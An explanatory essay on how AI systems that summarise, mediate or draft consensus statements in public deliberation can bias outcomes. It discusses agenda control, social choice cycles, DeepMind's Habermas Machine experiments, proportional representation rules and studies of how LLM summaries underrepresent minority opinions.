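# Whether AI systems that summarise, moderate or argue in public debate can manipulate deliberation

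## Deliberation, its manipulation, and the roles AI systems now play

Deliberation is discussion in which people weigh reasons before forming a judgement or making a decision. Juries, parliaments and school boards deliberate. Deliberative democracy is the view that political decisions are legitimate when they result from fair, reasoned discussion among those affected. In recent years, the organisers of such discussions have begun to use AI systems for parts of the work. Most of these are large language models (LLMs), which learn from text to read and write ordinary language. The systems summarise what citizens have written, moderate their discussions, draft statements that a group might endorse and, in some settings, argue with citizens.

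Political theorists have long known that a person who controls the right part of a discussion can bias its result even when everyone else speaks freely. AI systems that summarise or moderate have this kind of control, so the older literature on manipulation now applies to them too.

### What deliberation is supposed to do

The obvious alternative to deliberation is to ask people what they want and add up the answers. Jürgen Habermas (1929–2026), the German philosopher most closely associated with deliberative theory, thought this was inadequate. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* recounts, he objected to "decisionism", the view that values clash and leaders must choose among them or add them up. He objected equally to "technocracy", in which experts find the best means to goals such as growth or security without anyone debating which kind of growth or whose security.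 Both approaches treat what people want as fixed before politics starts, whereas deliberation makes sense only if people can change their opinions for reasons.

Theorists therefore emphasise giving reasons. *What Deliberative Democracy Means* ranks this requirement first among the features of deliberative democracy and holds that the reasons should appeal to principles that people looking for fair terms of cooperation cannot reasonably reject. "The majority favours the war" does not meet this standard. Bargaining and even secret government operations are still permissible on this view, as long as someone justifies their use in a deliberative process at some point.

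Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, adds practical conditions. Participants need relevant information and a roughly equal hearing, and they should aim at the common good and be able to trace the outcome back to the discussion. Automation weakens traceability most, because a citizen cannot easily check how software turned ten thousand comments into a five-page summary.

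Small forums come closest to meeting these conditions. In a citizens' assembly, a group of citizens, usually chosen by lot, hears evidence, discusses an issue and makes recommendations. In a deliberative poll, a random sample of citizens is surveyed before and after receiving information and discussing an issue. *Position* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026), a paper in favour of AI-assisted deliberation, cites studies in which participants in such forums learned facts and revised their views in response to evidence. It puts the typical assembly at 50 to 200 people. *Deliberative Muscles & AI* (Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues, 2026) counts more than 1,000 of these processes worldwide, but each one is slow and expensive. Online consultations reach far more people, who mostly state a view and leave without responding to anyone else. Governments have had no affordable way to hold in-depth discussions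 among that many people. AI tools appeal to organisers because adding a participant takes a little computing time instead of a day of a trained facilitator's work.

### How an honest vote can follow a rigged discussion

In a hypothetical block of forty flats, the lift keeps breaking down. The residents meet, everyone gets a turn to speak, and the votes are counted honestly. The chair wants a new lift, so she offers a choice between a new lift and no lift, leaving out a repair at a tenth of the price. She describes the £40,000 replacement as £2 a week per flat over ten years, which is roughly accurate, and dwells on the stairs that elderly neighbours would otherwise have to climb. She also says she compared three quotations, but she obtained only her cousin's.

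Leaving out the repair is agenda control, which means deciding which questions and options a group considers, and in what order. Quoting the weekly price is framing, which means presenting the same matter so that some considerations stand out more than others. Using the imaginary quotations is deceptive speech, which is speech intended or likely to produce false beliefs about the facts, the speaker or the speaker's aims.

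The chair never interfered with anyone's right to speak or vote. Those rights protect the meeting itself, but she influenced the decision beforehand, through her choice of options and the information everyone else relied on. Open discussion catches some of this. A resident who knows about lifts could propose the repair at the meeting, and a suspicious one could ask to see the quotations. The weekly price is harder to catch because the chair didn't lie about it, so a fact-checker would not object.

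In a national debate, whoever controls the forum is in the chair's position. In his first major book, *The Structural Transformation of the Public Sphere* (1962), Habermas traced how citizens once formed opinions together through newspapers, coffee houses and public meetings, and how economic elites later used their ownership of the media to manufacture opinion.

### Speech aimed at understanding and speech aimed at getting one's way

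Habermas's distinction between communicative and strategic action helps to identify what the chair did wrong, since it is acceptable to want a new lift and to press for one. In communicative action, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* explains it, speakers coordinate on a shared understanding that their goals are reasonable. In strategic action, each pursues their own goal and appeals to the other's desires and fears to achieve it. If A threatens B or promises B a reward, B may cooperate without finding any merit in A's project.

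Communicative action depends on three claims that speakers tacitly make whenever they talk to reach an understanding. They claim that their statement is true, that it is right or appropriate to make it in the circumstances, and that they are sincere. A listener may challenge any of these claims and ask for reasons, and Habermas reserves the word "discourse" for the exchange that follows. Lying depends on these claims too, because a lie works only if the listener believes the liar is telling the truth.

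Strategic action is manipulation only when it involves pretence. If the chair had announced that she would block the roof repairs until the others backed her lift, she would have been bargaining hard, but everyone would have known where they stood. Alan Gross, a scholar of rhetoric, quotes Habermas's 1982 description of manipulation, in which one participant "apparently accepts" the conditions of communicative action but deceives the others about failing to meet them. Habermas contrasted this with systematically distorted communication, in which participants deceive themselves and act strategically while believing that they seek understanding.

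AI systems are hard to fit into this scheme. An organiser may honestly believe that a summarising tool is neutral when it in fact biases the discussion. This organiser has no strategic aim, and so is neither hiding one from the participants nor self-deceived about one. Yet the discussion goes wrong in much the same way as it would under a manipulative chair. The claim to sincerity is also hard to apply to a text that no person wrote, although anyone can still check whether the text is true.

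### Four jobs for an AI system

An AI mediator summarises, moderates or drafts for participants in a debate, and the people who run it present it as neutral. An AI advocate argues for a position, openly or not. People have less reason to discount what a mediator writes, because they expect only an advocate to take a side. The deployer of either system is the body, such as a city council, that uses it in a debate and sets its instructions, while the developer is whoever trained it.

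Summarising has the clearest public examples. Weinberg reports that Engaged California, a government programme that first addressed rebuilding after the 2025 Los Angeles fires, uses LLM-based tools to sort large numbers of contributions into themes. In Fort Collins, Colorado, AI-enabled analysis helped the city work through more than 4,000 long-form responses on a contested land-use question. Weinberg presents both as gains in scale but does not compare the themes with the original comments, so the cases show that governments use such tools but not how accurate they are. Small assemblies also use summarisers. Chwalisz and colleagues describe organisers who give a transcript to a language model and show the group the result as "what you said"; practitioners liken the effect to a "layer of plastic wrap" between people and their own work. Chwalisz and colleagues prefer a rough first summary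 that a facilitator has checked and the group then revises.

A moderator or facilitator shapes a discussion as well as calling on speakers. *Facilitation in the AI Era* (Beacock and Saltz, 2025), a study by Google's technology incubator Jigsaw, reports interviews with 22 professional facilitators on six continents. The facilitators agreed that most of their work is designing the process, much of it before the participants meet. Once discussion starts, some intervene to stop a group from deciding too quickly. Many were already experimenting with AI, though developers had built few of the tools for facilitation.

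Automated moderation covers narrower tasks, such as screening comments for abuse, recommending comments to read and allotting speaking time. Enríquez and colleagues cite Google's Perspective API, which scores comments for toxicity, as a sign that civility checks can already run across the web. Chwalisz and colleagues are warier of AI moderators that decide who speaks when and enforce fixed speaking times regardless of the mood in the room. The Carnegie Council's *An Ethical Grey Zone* (2024) names the United Nations' digital dialogues for peace and the online platform Polis as places where AI agents moderate. Weinberg, however, classes Polis as an opinion-mapping tool, which finds clusters of agreement in a large group. These categories overlap, since a platform that groups comments and also selects which ones people see next is both summarising and moderating.

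As well as summarising, an LLM can draft a consensus statement, a text that the members of a group can jointly endorse, from their separate opinions. The Habermas Machine, an experimental system from Google DeepMind, does this. Chwalisz and colleagues worry that when consensus generators combine people's views without the people ever meeting, participants get no practice in sitting through a disagreement. They are more favourable to software that flags strong objections an emerging consensus has not addressed.

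The public record on advocates is less clear, because people who run them covertly prefer not to disclose it. The Carnegie Council noted in 2024 that chatbots had been used on social media for nearly a decade, for benign and harmful purposes, and that generative AI had made them more convincing and easier to build. Milder forms include LLMs that write contributions for participants to present as their own. Developers have also proposed "AI agents" that learn a citizen's stated preferences and exchange arguments with other agents in the citizen's place. Whether such an agent represents the citizen faithfully is a separate concern from how hard it pushes everyone else.

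Researchers have studied some of these functions much more than others. In *AI and Deliberation*, Friess, Weinmann and Warné (2025) sorted 171 articles on AI in online discussion by the deliberative norm each addressed. Of these, 115 dealt with rationality, for example by mapping which arguments support or contradict each other. Far fewer addressed equality among participants, or reciprocity, meaning that people answer one another. Friess and colleagues collected the articles in June and July 2022, before LLM chatbots reached a mass public, so the count is weak evidence about the tools now in use. It does suggest that developers tried to make arguments more orderly well before many of them considered whether participants were heard equally.

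### Steering, manipulation and responsibility

In another version of the forty-flats example, the residents email their views and the chair asks an LLM for a one-page summary. Two residents suggest the repair, but the summary omits it and the meeting votes for a new lift. People who complain about a case like this tend to conflate three questions: whether the system changed the outcome, whether it did so by bypassing people's judgement, and whether anyone is responsible.

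The omission alone does not show that the summary changed the outcome, since the repair might have lost anyway. Establishing that would require knowing what the same residents, or similar ones, decide after reading a different summary or none. If the omission did shift the vote, the summary steered the meeting. Steering here means that a system causes views or decisions to change in a particular direction, whether or not anyone intended it. This is not in itself a fault, because deliberation is supposed to change minds. A summary that brought the cheap repair to everyone's notice would also have steered the meeting.

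Manipulation concerns how the change came about. Noggle's *Manipulation in Politics* (2021) begins from the idea of getting someone to do something they were not initially inclined to do. Good arguments and threats can both achieve that, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) notes that theorists typically distinguish manipulation from both rational persuasion and coercion. The working definition is influence that gets round people's judgement instead of informing it, though philosophers disagree about whether it must also be intended or hidden. The residents could not weigh a repair they had never heard of, so the summary did get round their judgement on that point, at least on accounts that do not require intent. Telling them that an AI wrote the summary would not have helped them much. Enríquez and colleagues similarly observe that a system could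 be fully open about its mechanisms and still undermine deliberation. Manipulation can also fail, as when a bot posts lies that readers ignore.

Responsibility depends on what people did and knew. The chair may have told the model to stick to the main options, or noticed the omission and kept quiet, or never read the emails. The developer may have trained a model that tends to drop rare suggestions. Either could argue that a one-page summary has to leave something out.

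A similar excuse comes up in the debate over nudges, small changes in how a choice is presented that are meant to lead people to choose better. Some defenders of nudges argue that every choice needs some framing, so choosing the frame deliberately is not manipulative. Against this, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man on a crowded subway car, where some bumping is inevitable, who deliberately bumps a rival for a job out of the closing doors. The inevitability of some bumping does not excuse him, and the same reasoning would apply to a chair who instructed the model to omit the repair.

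The argument is less helpful when the omission is accidental. Public bodies are often in a worse position to check a summary than the chair, who could have gone back to the forty emails. According to Weinberg, institutions that buy AI tools for deliberation routinely waive their rights to audit the algorithms, or exercise them poorly. A council that waives these rights may not have intended a summary's omissions, but it chose to give up its means of finding them.

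## Control of the agenda: who decides what is put to the group

The chair in the block of flats won by leaving the cheap repair off the list. She might have won even if she had listed it, because the order in which a group votes on three or more options can decide the result. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups turn individual preferences into one decision, explains why.

### Winning by choosing the order

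Suppose three committee members rank three options from best to worst. Priya's order is A, B, C; Tom's is B, C, A; and Ruth's is C, A, B. In votes between two options, A beats B with the votes of Priya and Ruth, B beats C with those of Priya and Tom, and C beats A with those of Tom and Ruth. The group's preferences form a cycle, so whatever it chooses, two of the three members would prefer another option.

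Committees often choose among three options by voting on two of them, then voting between the winner and the third. Here, whoever sets the order of the votes can decide the outcome.

| Opening vote | Option held back | Winner if everyone votes sincerely | Winner if everyone looks ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | C | C | B |
| B against C | A | A | C |
| C against A | B | B | A |

If the members vote for what they prefer at each step, the option introduced last always wins. A chair who wants C holds it back until A has beaten B. The members can partly defend themselves by looking ahead. When C is held back, Priya can see that A would later lose to C, her least favourite, so she votes for B in the first round although she prefers A, and B wins. But each order still produces a different winner, so a chair who expects the members to look ahead picks a different order from the table.

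William Riker, an American political scientist, thought that politicians looked for situations like this. He coined the word "heresthetic" for the art of setting up a choice so as to win it, as opposed to rhetoric, the art of changing people's minds. Heresthetic includes controlling the agenda, voting against one's real preference, and raising a new issue that splits an existing majority. In *The Art of Political Manipulation* (1986), Riker describes a case in which the Roman Senate had to decide the fate of a dead consul's freedmen, whom some suspected of killing him. Some senators wanted to acquit them, some to banish them and some to execute them. Pliny the Younger favoured acquittal and secured a single three-way vote, in which he expected the acquitters to be the largest group. His opponents could see what he was doing, so the leader of the execution party joined the banishers, and banishment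 won.

In 1976 Richard McKelvey proved a much more general result. He treated policies as points on a map, with, say, the tax rate along one side and the defence budget along the other, and assumed that each voter prefers points closer to their own ideal. The voters' ideals rarely balance around a point that no majority wants to leave. When they don't, a series of majority votes can lead from any point on the map to any other, even to a policy that every voter likes less than the one they started with. To control the outcome this way, though, the agenda setter must know everyone's preferences and be free to propose anything, and the voters must judge each proposal without considering later votes.

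Charles Plott and Michael Levine found that an agenda setter with imperfect knowledge could still steer a group's choice. When their flying club had to choose a fleet of aircraft, they designed the meeting's agenda to produce the fleet they wanted, and the club chose it. In laboratory experiments published in 1978, they paid participants according to which option their group picked. The agenda divided the options into sets, and each vote eliminated a set until one option remained. Different divisions led groups to different options, largely as Plott and Levine had predicted by assuming that people follow simple rules, such as voting for the set that contains their favourite. This kind of agenda is most reliable for its designer when members know little about each other's preferences, because they then cannot regroup as the senators did.

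### Keeping a matter off the list

A chair who controls the order in which options are considered still has to let the group hear every one. In "Two Faces of Power" (1962), the political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz described how people can keep an issue from being raised at all. Their colleagues measured power by who won open disputes. Bachrach and Baratz objected that some people exercise power by confining public debate to matters that cannot hurt them. In one of their examples, a professor resolves in his office to attack a long-standing policy at the next faculty meeting, but stays silent when the moment comes.

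Their critics replied that nobody can count events that did not happen. A researcher would have to show that someone had a grievance and that something stopped it from reaching the meeting. Written consultations are easier to study in this respect than faculty meetings. If participants submit their views as text and the organiser keeps the drafts, anyone with access can check which proposals were left out, although this does not reveal grievances that people never submitted.

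### What discussion can do about cycles

Riker argued that if the winner depends on the order of voting, "the will of the people" means nothing apart from the procedure that produced it. This gave deliberative democrats reason to worry, because free discussion seems likely to bring in more options and considerations, and so more chances of a cycle.

John Dryzek and Christian List replied in 2003 that deliberation can have the opposite effect. One of their arguments is that people who talk a problem through may come to agree on what they are disagreeing about. The residents might come to see the lift as a question of how much to spend, with doing nothing at one end of a line, a repair in the middle and a new lift at the other. If each person has a favourite point on that line and likes options less the further they are from it, their preferences are "single-peaked", and majority cycles cannot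 occur. With an odd number of voters, the middle voter's favourite beats every other option, so it wins whatever the order of voting. The cycle among Priya, Tom and Ruth cannot fit on any such line, because each option is somebody's last choice, and with single-peaked preferences nobody ranks the middle option last.

List, Robert Luskin, James Fishkin and Iain McLean used data from deliberative polls in 2013 to test whether deliberation leads more people to rank the options along a common line. For each issue, they compared the largest share of participants whose rankings fitted such a line before and after deliberation. The share generally rose, and it rose more on issues that had received little public attention and among participants who seemed to have deliberated effectively. Agreement on the substance did not generally increase, so the participants had not simply converged on the same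 answer.

This is decent evidence that deliberation makes cycles less likely, but the gains were smaller on prominent issues, where someone has the most reason to fix the agenda. Cycles may also have been rarer to begin with than Riker believed. If Priya, Tom and Ruth had each picked one of the six possible rankings at random, only 12 of the 216 combinations would have produced a cycle. The political theorist Gerry Mackie re-examined Riker's historical cases in *Democracy Defended* (2003) and argued that the evidence for cycles in them was poor.

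However, someone has to suggest the line. A chair who opens the meeting by saying the question is how much to spend makes it harder to ask who should pay. Agreeing on a line also doesn't help an option that is missing from it.

### How the Habermas Machine arrives at a statement

The Habermas Machine is the best-documented AI mediator, and its developers gave more thought to fair voting than most organisers do. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes how it works. A group of about five people receives a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each person has five minutes to privately write an opinion and some reasons for it, typically about 65 words in total. A language model then reads all the opinions and drafts sixteen candidate group statements.

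The participants do not see these sixteen candidates. A smaller language model, called a reward model, first estimates how much each participant would agree with each candidate, based on that participant's own opinion. The developers had trained it on earlier participants' rankings using a standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model. If the model gives statement X a score of $x$ for a certain person and statement Y a score of $y$, the estimated probability that the person prefers X is $e^x/(e^x+e^y)$. If X scores one point higher than Y, that probability is 73%. The scores give each participant a predicted ranking of all sixteen candidates, and the system uses these rankings as ballots in a simulated election.

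It counts them by the Schulze method, which compares every pair of candidates. A candidate that beats each of the others head to head wins. If there is a cycle, the method looks at chains of victories (X beats Y, Y beats Z), rates each chain by its narrowest victory, and elects the candidate with the strongest chains. The method also has independence of clones, which means that several nearly identical drafts cannot split the vote and let a less popular one through.

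The system runs this procedure several times, and the participants rank the resulting statements themselves. The same rule determines the winner, which the participants criticise, again in private. The models use the critiques to draft and select new statements, and the participants rank these too. Finally, each person chooses between the best initial statement and the best revised one. The round takes about 15 minutes.

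This design prevents the trick in the table above because the Schulze method considers all the pairs at once and leaves no order to arrange. But leaving out a candidate can still change the result. In the cycle among Priya, Tom and Ruth, B wins if A is left out, C wins if B is left out, and A wins if C is left out.

### What the experiments found

Tessler and colleagues ran their studies in the United Kingdom with 5,734 participants. To compare the machine with human mediators, they recruited 75 groups of six and randomly assigned one member of each group to mediate. These mediators received some training and a bonus for each statement that the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human's 56% of the time. The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words against 105, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after a correction for length.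 Outside raters found them clearer and more informative, though no better at including the minority view. The human mediators were amateurs, so the result does not show that the system would outperform a professional.

Participants preferred statements that took their critiques into account. Across three further sets of groups, they chose the revised statement over the initial one 64% to 68% of the time. People might prefer a later draft because they have put work into it, so the researchers ran another experiment in which participants wrote critiques and then compared statements from a system that had been given the critiques with statements from one that had not. They ranked the critique-based statements higher.

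The groups also became less divided. The gap between the percentages of members on each side of an issue widened by about eight percentage points on average. In the first set of groups, the share of groups entirely on one side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. The gap did not change when participants only read and rated each other's opinions, with no group statement. Groups converged similarly in rounds where a human mediator's statement won, so the cause may be mediation in general more than anything specific to the machine.

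The last study was a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people, selected to resemble the UK population, who discussed nine questions over three weekly sessions. On five of them, opinion tended to move in the same direction across the groups. Support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country from 39% to 51%. Habermas would hope for such shifts if the participants were responding to good reasons, but a biased mediator would also produce them.

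Tessler and colleagues checked for bias by using software that turns text into numbers to place each opinion and group statement on a line from "disagree" to "agree". Groups did not reliably move towards agreement when their statements leaned that way. The estimated effect was slightly positive but too imprecise to distinguish from zero, so a modest effect remains possible. Measured on the same line, minority opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the initial statements, equal to the minority's average share of the group, and 0.36 in the revised statements.

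These are useful checks on whether the machine favours one side. They are much weaker as checks on the agenda, because a scale from "disagree" to "agree" has no place for a third option. A statement that fairly weighs a new lift against no lift would score well even if it left out other options.

### A statement that nobody drafted

Five residents send their views on the broken lift to a system of this kind. Two want a new lift, would accept a repair, and would hate to leave things as they are. Two others are worried about money, so they would rather wait, would accept a repair, and strongly oppose a new lift. The fifth, Mrs Okafor, wants the repair and would choose a new lift over waiting.

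If the model drafts a statement for each course, the repair wins. It beats the new lift by three votes to two, with the support of Mrs Okafor and the two who are worried about money. It beats waiting by the same margin, with the support of Mrs Okafor and the two who want a new lift. But if all sixteen drafts are versions of "replace the lift, with help for those who cannot pay" or "wait until the building's finances improve", the new lift wins by three to two. This can happen even if the reward model predicts every ranking correctly and the votes are counted honestly. Independence of clones does not help, because it deals with too many versions of one idea, and here none of the drafts proposes the repair.

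Dryzek and List's answer to Riker would not help here either. All five residents rank the options as if along a single line from waiting, through repair, to replacement, so there is no cycle and a clear best compromise exists. The group misses that compromise only because nobody wrote it down.

At the critique stage, Mrs Okafor can write that the statement ignores the repair, and the experiments suggest that the system does use such comments. But her objection still goes through the same drafting model, as one critique among five. She also doesn't know that all four of her neighbours would settle for a repair, because she has never read what they wrote, whereas at an ordinary meeting she could have asked them.

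Tessler, Evans and colleagues acknowledge this gap in a later paper, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (2026), noting that voters may feel poorly represented by the candidates even when the count is fair. Their original system avoided exact duplicates but had no special mechanism to make the drafts diverse or representative. Ideally, they say, the drafts would reflect the range of views in the group proportionally and offer different compromises.

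The assessment also found that the simulated election did more than any other part of the system to produce statements people endorsed. The choice of statement therefore depends heavily on the reward model, which may be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English or have difficulty expressing themselves. If its predictions for Mrs Okafor are wrong, a statement about repairs could be among the sixteen drafts and still never reach the residents. Tessler and colleagues suggest showing participants the predictions so that they can correct them.

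In larger groups, a proposal could be dropped at more stages. The assessment describes a hypothetical 1,000 residents at 100 virtual tables of ten. The system would find common ground at each table, then among clusters of ten tables, and then among the clusters. Tessler and colleagues favour this arrangement partly because participants could inspect the statements at every level, which would help anyone trying to trace what happened to the repair. But the repair would have to stay in through three rounds of drafting, and if its supporters sat at different tables, they might never learn how many of them there were.

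### Whether to aim for agreement at all

Critics of the Habermas Machine mostly start with the earlier decision to ask for a common statement. Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, argues that the design treats agreement as a required outcome. Deliberation among people can end with the discovery that they want incompatible things. He regards that as a legitimate result, but it can only be a failure for a machine built to produce agreement. He thinks the developers misread Habermas, who held that speakers must be open to agreement but need not reach it, and that any agreement stays open to challenge.

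Palomo Hernández also objects to how the questions were produced. The developers wrote 175 sample questions, and a language model used them to generate 10,000 more. About 5,500 remained after the developers removed unsuitable ones, including those likely to provoke offensive comments. He points out that the samples asked about horoscopes and about whether to "further increase" taxes on corporations, a wording that implies taxes have already gone up. He argues that a model that extrapolates from what people have found divisive in the past will not produce questions about matters that everyone has so far taken for granted. Bachrach and Baratz had a similar concern. But Palomo Hernández concedes that generating questions is not strictly part of the machine, which could work on questions that participants choose. For the virtual assembly, the researchers picked topics that earlier participants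 had rated as important. The objection applies better to whoever decides what a consultation covers, with or without AI.

In *Computation and Deliberation*, on BLOG@CACM, the technology ethicist Henrik Skaug Sætra objects that participants never exchange arguments, and he denies that the process counts as deliberation at all. He adds that people who see the machine as neutral may examine its statements less critically. Volpe, in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, accepts that AI can benefit deliberation but has doubts about the kind of agreement a consensus generator produces and about its moral inclusivity.

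Tessler and colleagues have a reasonable defence. By "common ground" they mean propositions that people accept for the purposes of a conversation, which need not be their deep beliefs. A group statement can record where members agree and disagree, and so set the agenda for a later discussion. The system's outputs are proposals that people may criticise, revise or reject. In the 2024 surveys, participants almost never reported unwanted pressure to adopt a view. Writing in private may also help people who would keep quiet in a meeting.

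The right to reject is the most important part of this defence, and the experiments gave participants only a limited form of it. Participants could say that they strongly disagreed with a statement, but their final choice was between the initial winner and the revised winner, with no option to reject both. The procedure returned a group statement even if ratings were low. This does little harm in an experiment, but a council that published the winning text as its residents' view would need to publish the ratings next to it or let the group decline to issue a statement.

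The purpose of the process is still disputed. Palomo Hernández argues that even a perfectly representative list of drafts would not make it deliberative. His standard is too demanding for a body that has to agree a text by a deadline, and it would also rule out much ordinary mediation between people. His point is stronger where the conflict is real and one side would lose if it were smoothed over. In such cases, the decision to look for common ground is itself a decision about the agenda, made before anyone has written anything.

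### Guaranteed places for large enough groups

One remedy is to publish a short list of statements instead of a single one, with a mathematical guarantee about whom the list represents. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (Hafid, Berriche and Cointet, 2026) compares several rules for choosing such a list, using data from Remesh, a platform where people write opinions and vote on a few written by others.

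Suppose ninety people vote on comments about their town and the organiser has room for three. Sixty of them approve the same dozen comments about parking. The other thirty approve only one comment, about buses. If the organiser takes the three most popular comments, all three are about parking. A rule called justified representation forbids this. It applies to any group whose members all approve the same comment, if the group is at least as large as the number of people divided by the number of places, which is thirty here. At least one person in each such group must approve something on the final list, so the list must include the comment about buses.

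Requiring only one satisfied person per group is a weak condition. Hafid and colleagues point out that two very popular opinions in a list of seven may be enough to meet it, which leaves the other five places open to any opinion. Balanced justified representation is stricter. It must be possible to assign every participant to one of the chosen opinions so that each opinion represents roughly the same number of people, and large like-minded groups are protected under that assignment. Hafid and colleagues add a condition against near-duplicate opinions. In their tests, no rule was best on every democratic criterion, but theirs best balanced representation and diversity for lists of about one to five opinions.

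These rules choose among comments that participants have already written. In 2023, Sara Fish and colleagues extended the approach to newly drafted text under the name "generative social choice". A language model looks for the statement that would best satisfy some group of the required size, assigns those people to it, and repeats the search with everyone who is left. The process provably gives balanced representation if the model finds the best statement each time and correctly predicts who would approve it. For the five residents, the first condition amounts to assuming that the model will propose the repair. Whether a given model meets these conditions has to be tested separately.

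An organiser who sets the number of places on the list also sets how large a group must be to qualify for the guarantee. The group that approved the comment about buses needed thirty members because there were three places, but with five it would have needed only eighteen. When there is only one place, as with a single consensus statement, the guarantee applies only if the whole population approves some statement in common. This makes justified representation nearly useless for the Habermas Machine in its present form.

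Every such rule assumes a view of what it means to represent people. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, observe that these assumptions are rarely stated. They agree with Riker that no collective will exists independently of the procedure used to find it, from which he inferred that voting can do little more than remove bad rulers. They conclude that a machine's summary of the public's view is one reasonable picture among several, which can help people understand each other but should not bind them.

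### From the chair to the drafting model

An AI mediator that drafts the options can control the agenda as the chair did when she left out the repair. It decides what the group can choose, and fair voting afterwards cannot restore an option it left out. This power comes with drafting, so a human mediator who meets each person separately has it too, as the amateur mediators in the experiments did. The Habermas Machine does not have control through the order of voting, but any system that put proposals to a group two at a time would.

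How often this changes a result is unknown. The closest evidence is the comparison with human mediators, who were amateurs. Participants preferred a mediator's statement, which came from outside the machine's list, to the machine's winner 44% of the time. Some of those preferences must have been about style, and they were individual choices, not group decisions. Still, the machine's winner was often not the text a participant would have liked best. A direct test would let participants or independent writers add candidates to the machine's sixteen and count how often an addition wins. It would cost little more than the experiments Tessler and colleagues have already run.

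As with the chair's one-page summary, an accidental omission counts as manipulation only if the definition doesn't require intent. A deployer who told the model to leave out repairs would be manipulating the residents under any definition, although they would read the same statement in either case.

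## Summaries that leave views out

In most consultations, participants don't vote on drafted statements. Someone writes up what people said, and a council or ministry reads the write-up and decides. Officials who have a summary rarely read the comments behind it, so a proposal it omits has little chance. Participants rely on summaries too. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) points out that facilitators in citizens' assemblies summarise continually during the discussions and again afterwards for policymakers and the public. A group that meets several times starts its second meeting from the notes of the first, and a member whose point is missing has to notice the omission and raise the point again. Whoever writes the notes therefore has some control over the agenda, even if their wording doesn't change readers' opinions.

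### Omission, misattribution and lost emphasis

A careless summariser could leave out Mrs Okafor, who wants the lift repaired, or misattribute a view to her by listing her among the supporters of a new lift. It could also record her preference correctly but omit her reason, that a repair is cheaper, or how strongly she feels. Readers then cannot weigh her reason or tell a mild preference from a fierce objection. Mrs Okafor can correct a misattribution if she reads the summary, but an outsider is unlikely to spot an omission because nothing on the page looks wrong.

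Standard tests of summaries are bad at catching these errors. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (Cunningham, Cross and Greene, 2025) shows this with a toy debate about office spending. John supports spending more on doughnuts, Paul thinks that would be a waste of money, and Ringo wants pastries. The researchers scored summaries of the debate with BERTScore, a common measure of how close two texts are in meaning. A faithful summary scored 0.79, one that swapped John's and Paul's opinions scored 0.72, and one that omitted Ringo scored 0.71, but an accurate paraphrase scored only 0.62. A developer who relied on this score would prefer a summary that reverses two people's positions to one that reports them accurately in different words.

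Cunningham and colleagues therefore check each speaker separately. A second language model reads only the summary and reconstructs what each person said, and the software compares each reconstruction with the original speech. On this test the swapped version falls to 0.50 and the version without Ringo falls to 0.51, while the paraphrase scores 0.56.

### True sentences and a false balance

Every sentence in a summary can be accurate while the summary as a whole misstates the balance of opinion. Suppose all forty residents write in about the lift, and the summary reads: "Several residents want a new lift. They point out that elderly neighbours struggle with the stairs. They add that a new lift would come with a guarantee. Some residents would prefer a repair. Others would rather wait."

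| View | Residents | Share of residents | Sentences | Share of summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair | 22 | 55% | 1 | 20% |
| New lift | 12 | 30% | 3 | 60% |
| Wait | 6 | 15% | 1 | 20% |

Every sentence is true, since "some" is accurate for 22 people and "several" for 12. But most readers would conclude that the new lift has more support, when ten fewer residents favour it than the repair.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Fair Abstractive Summarization of Diverse Perspectives*, count a summary as unfair if any group's share of it is less than 80% of that group's share of the source text. If the residents' emails are equally long, the supporters of a repair need at least 44% of the summary, but they have 20%.

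*Explanation Systems for Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting* (2026) reports an audit of a lopsided summary, which consisted of statements selected from real input. Infrastructure and transit accounted for 21% of the input but got no places in the summary. Urban planning and the environment accounted for 16% of the input and got half the places, while education and youth accounted for 9% and got 30%. Selecting people's own statements avoids attributing to them things they didn't say, but it does not ensure that the selection is balanced.

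A summary should sometimes give a view more space than its share of support would suggest, though. If only two residents had thought of the repair, it would still deserve a prominent sentence, because it might change the minds of the other thirty-eight. If the software counts correctly, printing the number of supporters next to each argument would serve both a council that wants to know how common each view is and a group that needs the range of reasons for its next discussion. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026) describes earlier work in which researchers asked models to work out how common each opinion was before writing. This helped larger models cover minority opinions better, but smaller ones often struggled with the counting.

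### Three thousand opinions and eighteen summarisers

Zhu and colleagues tested LLM summaries of public opinion on a larger scale. They put ten questions to a representative sample of Americans, with 300 different people answering each. Half the questions offered two sides, such as whether the Trump administration's tariffs would have a positive or negative effect on the country. The rest were open, such as how AI had changed people's lives. Five LLMs then wrote 750 summaries of batches of these 3,000 opinions.

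Another 4,500 people each wrote an opinion on the question, then rated one summary from 1 to 5 on how well it reflected their perspective, how informative and neutral it was, and whether they would approve of policymakers using it. They also compared it with a second summary. Because collecting ratings like these for every model would be slow and expensive, the researchers trained a small language model to predict them on a scale from 0 to 1. They used it to score summaries by 18 LLMs, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

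The average scores were close together, from 0.55 for the weakest model to 0.62 for the strongest. They rose as the number of opinions in a batch increased from ten to about a hundred, then levelled off.

To study how summaries treat minority views, Zhu and colleagues collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions and asked participants whether their view differed from that of most people in the country. Every model's summaries scored lower on representing the opinions of those who said yes than on representing everyone else's. The gap was as large as 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on how AI had changed people's lives.

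People can be wrong about what others think, so the researchers also tried a definition that doesn't rely on people's judgement. Across all ten questions, they used software to flag opinions whose content was far from the rest. These opinions scored about 0.036 lower on average, while randomly chosen groups of the same size scored only 0.001 lower. The average gap for each model was between 0.031 and 0.040, so switching models would have made little difference.

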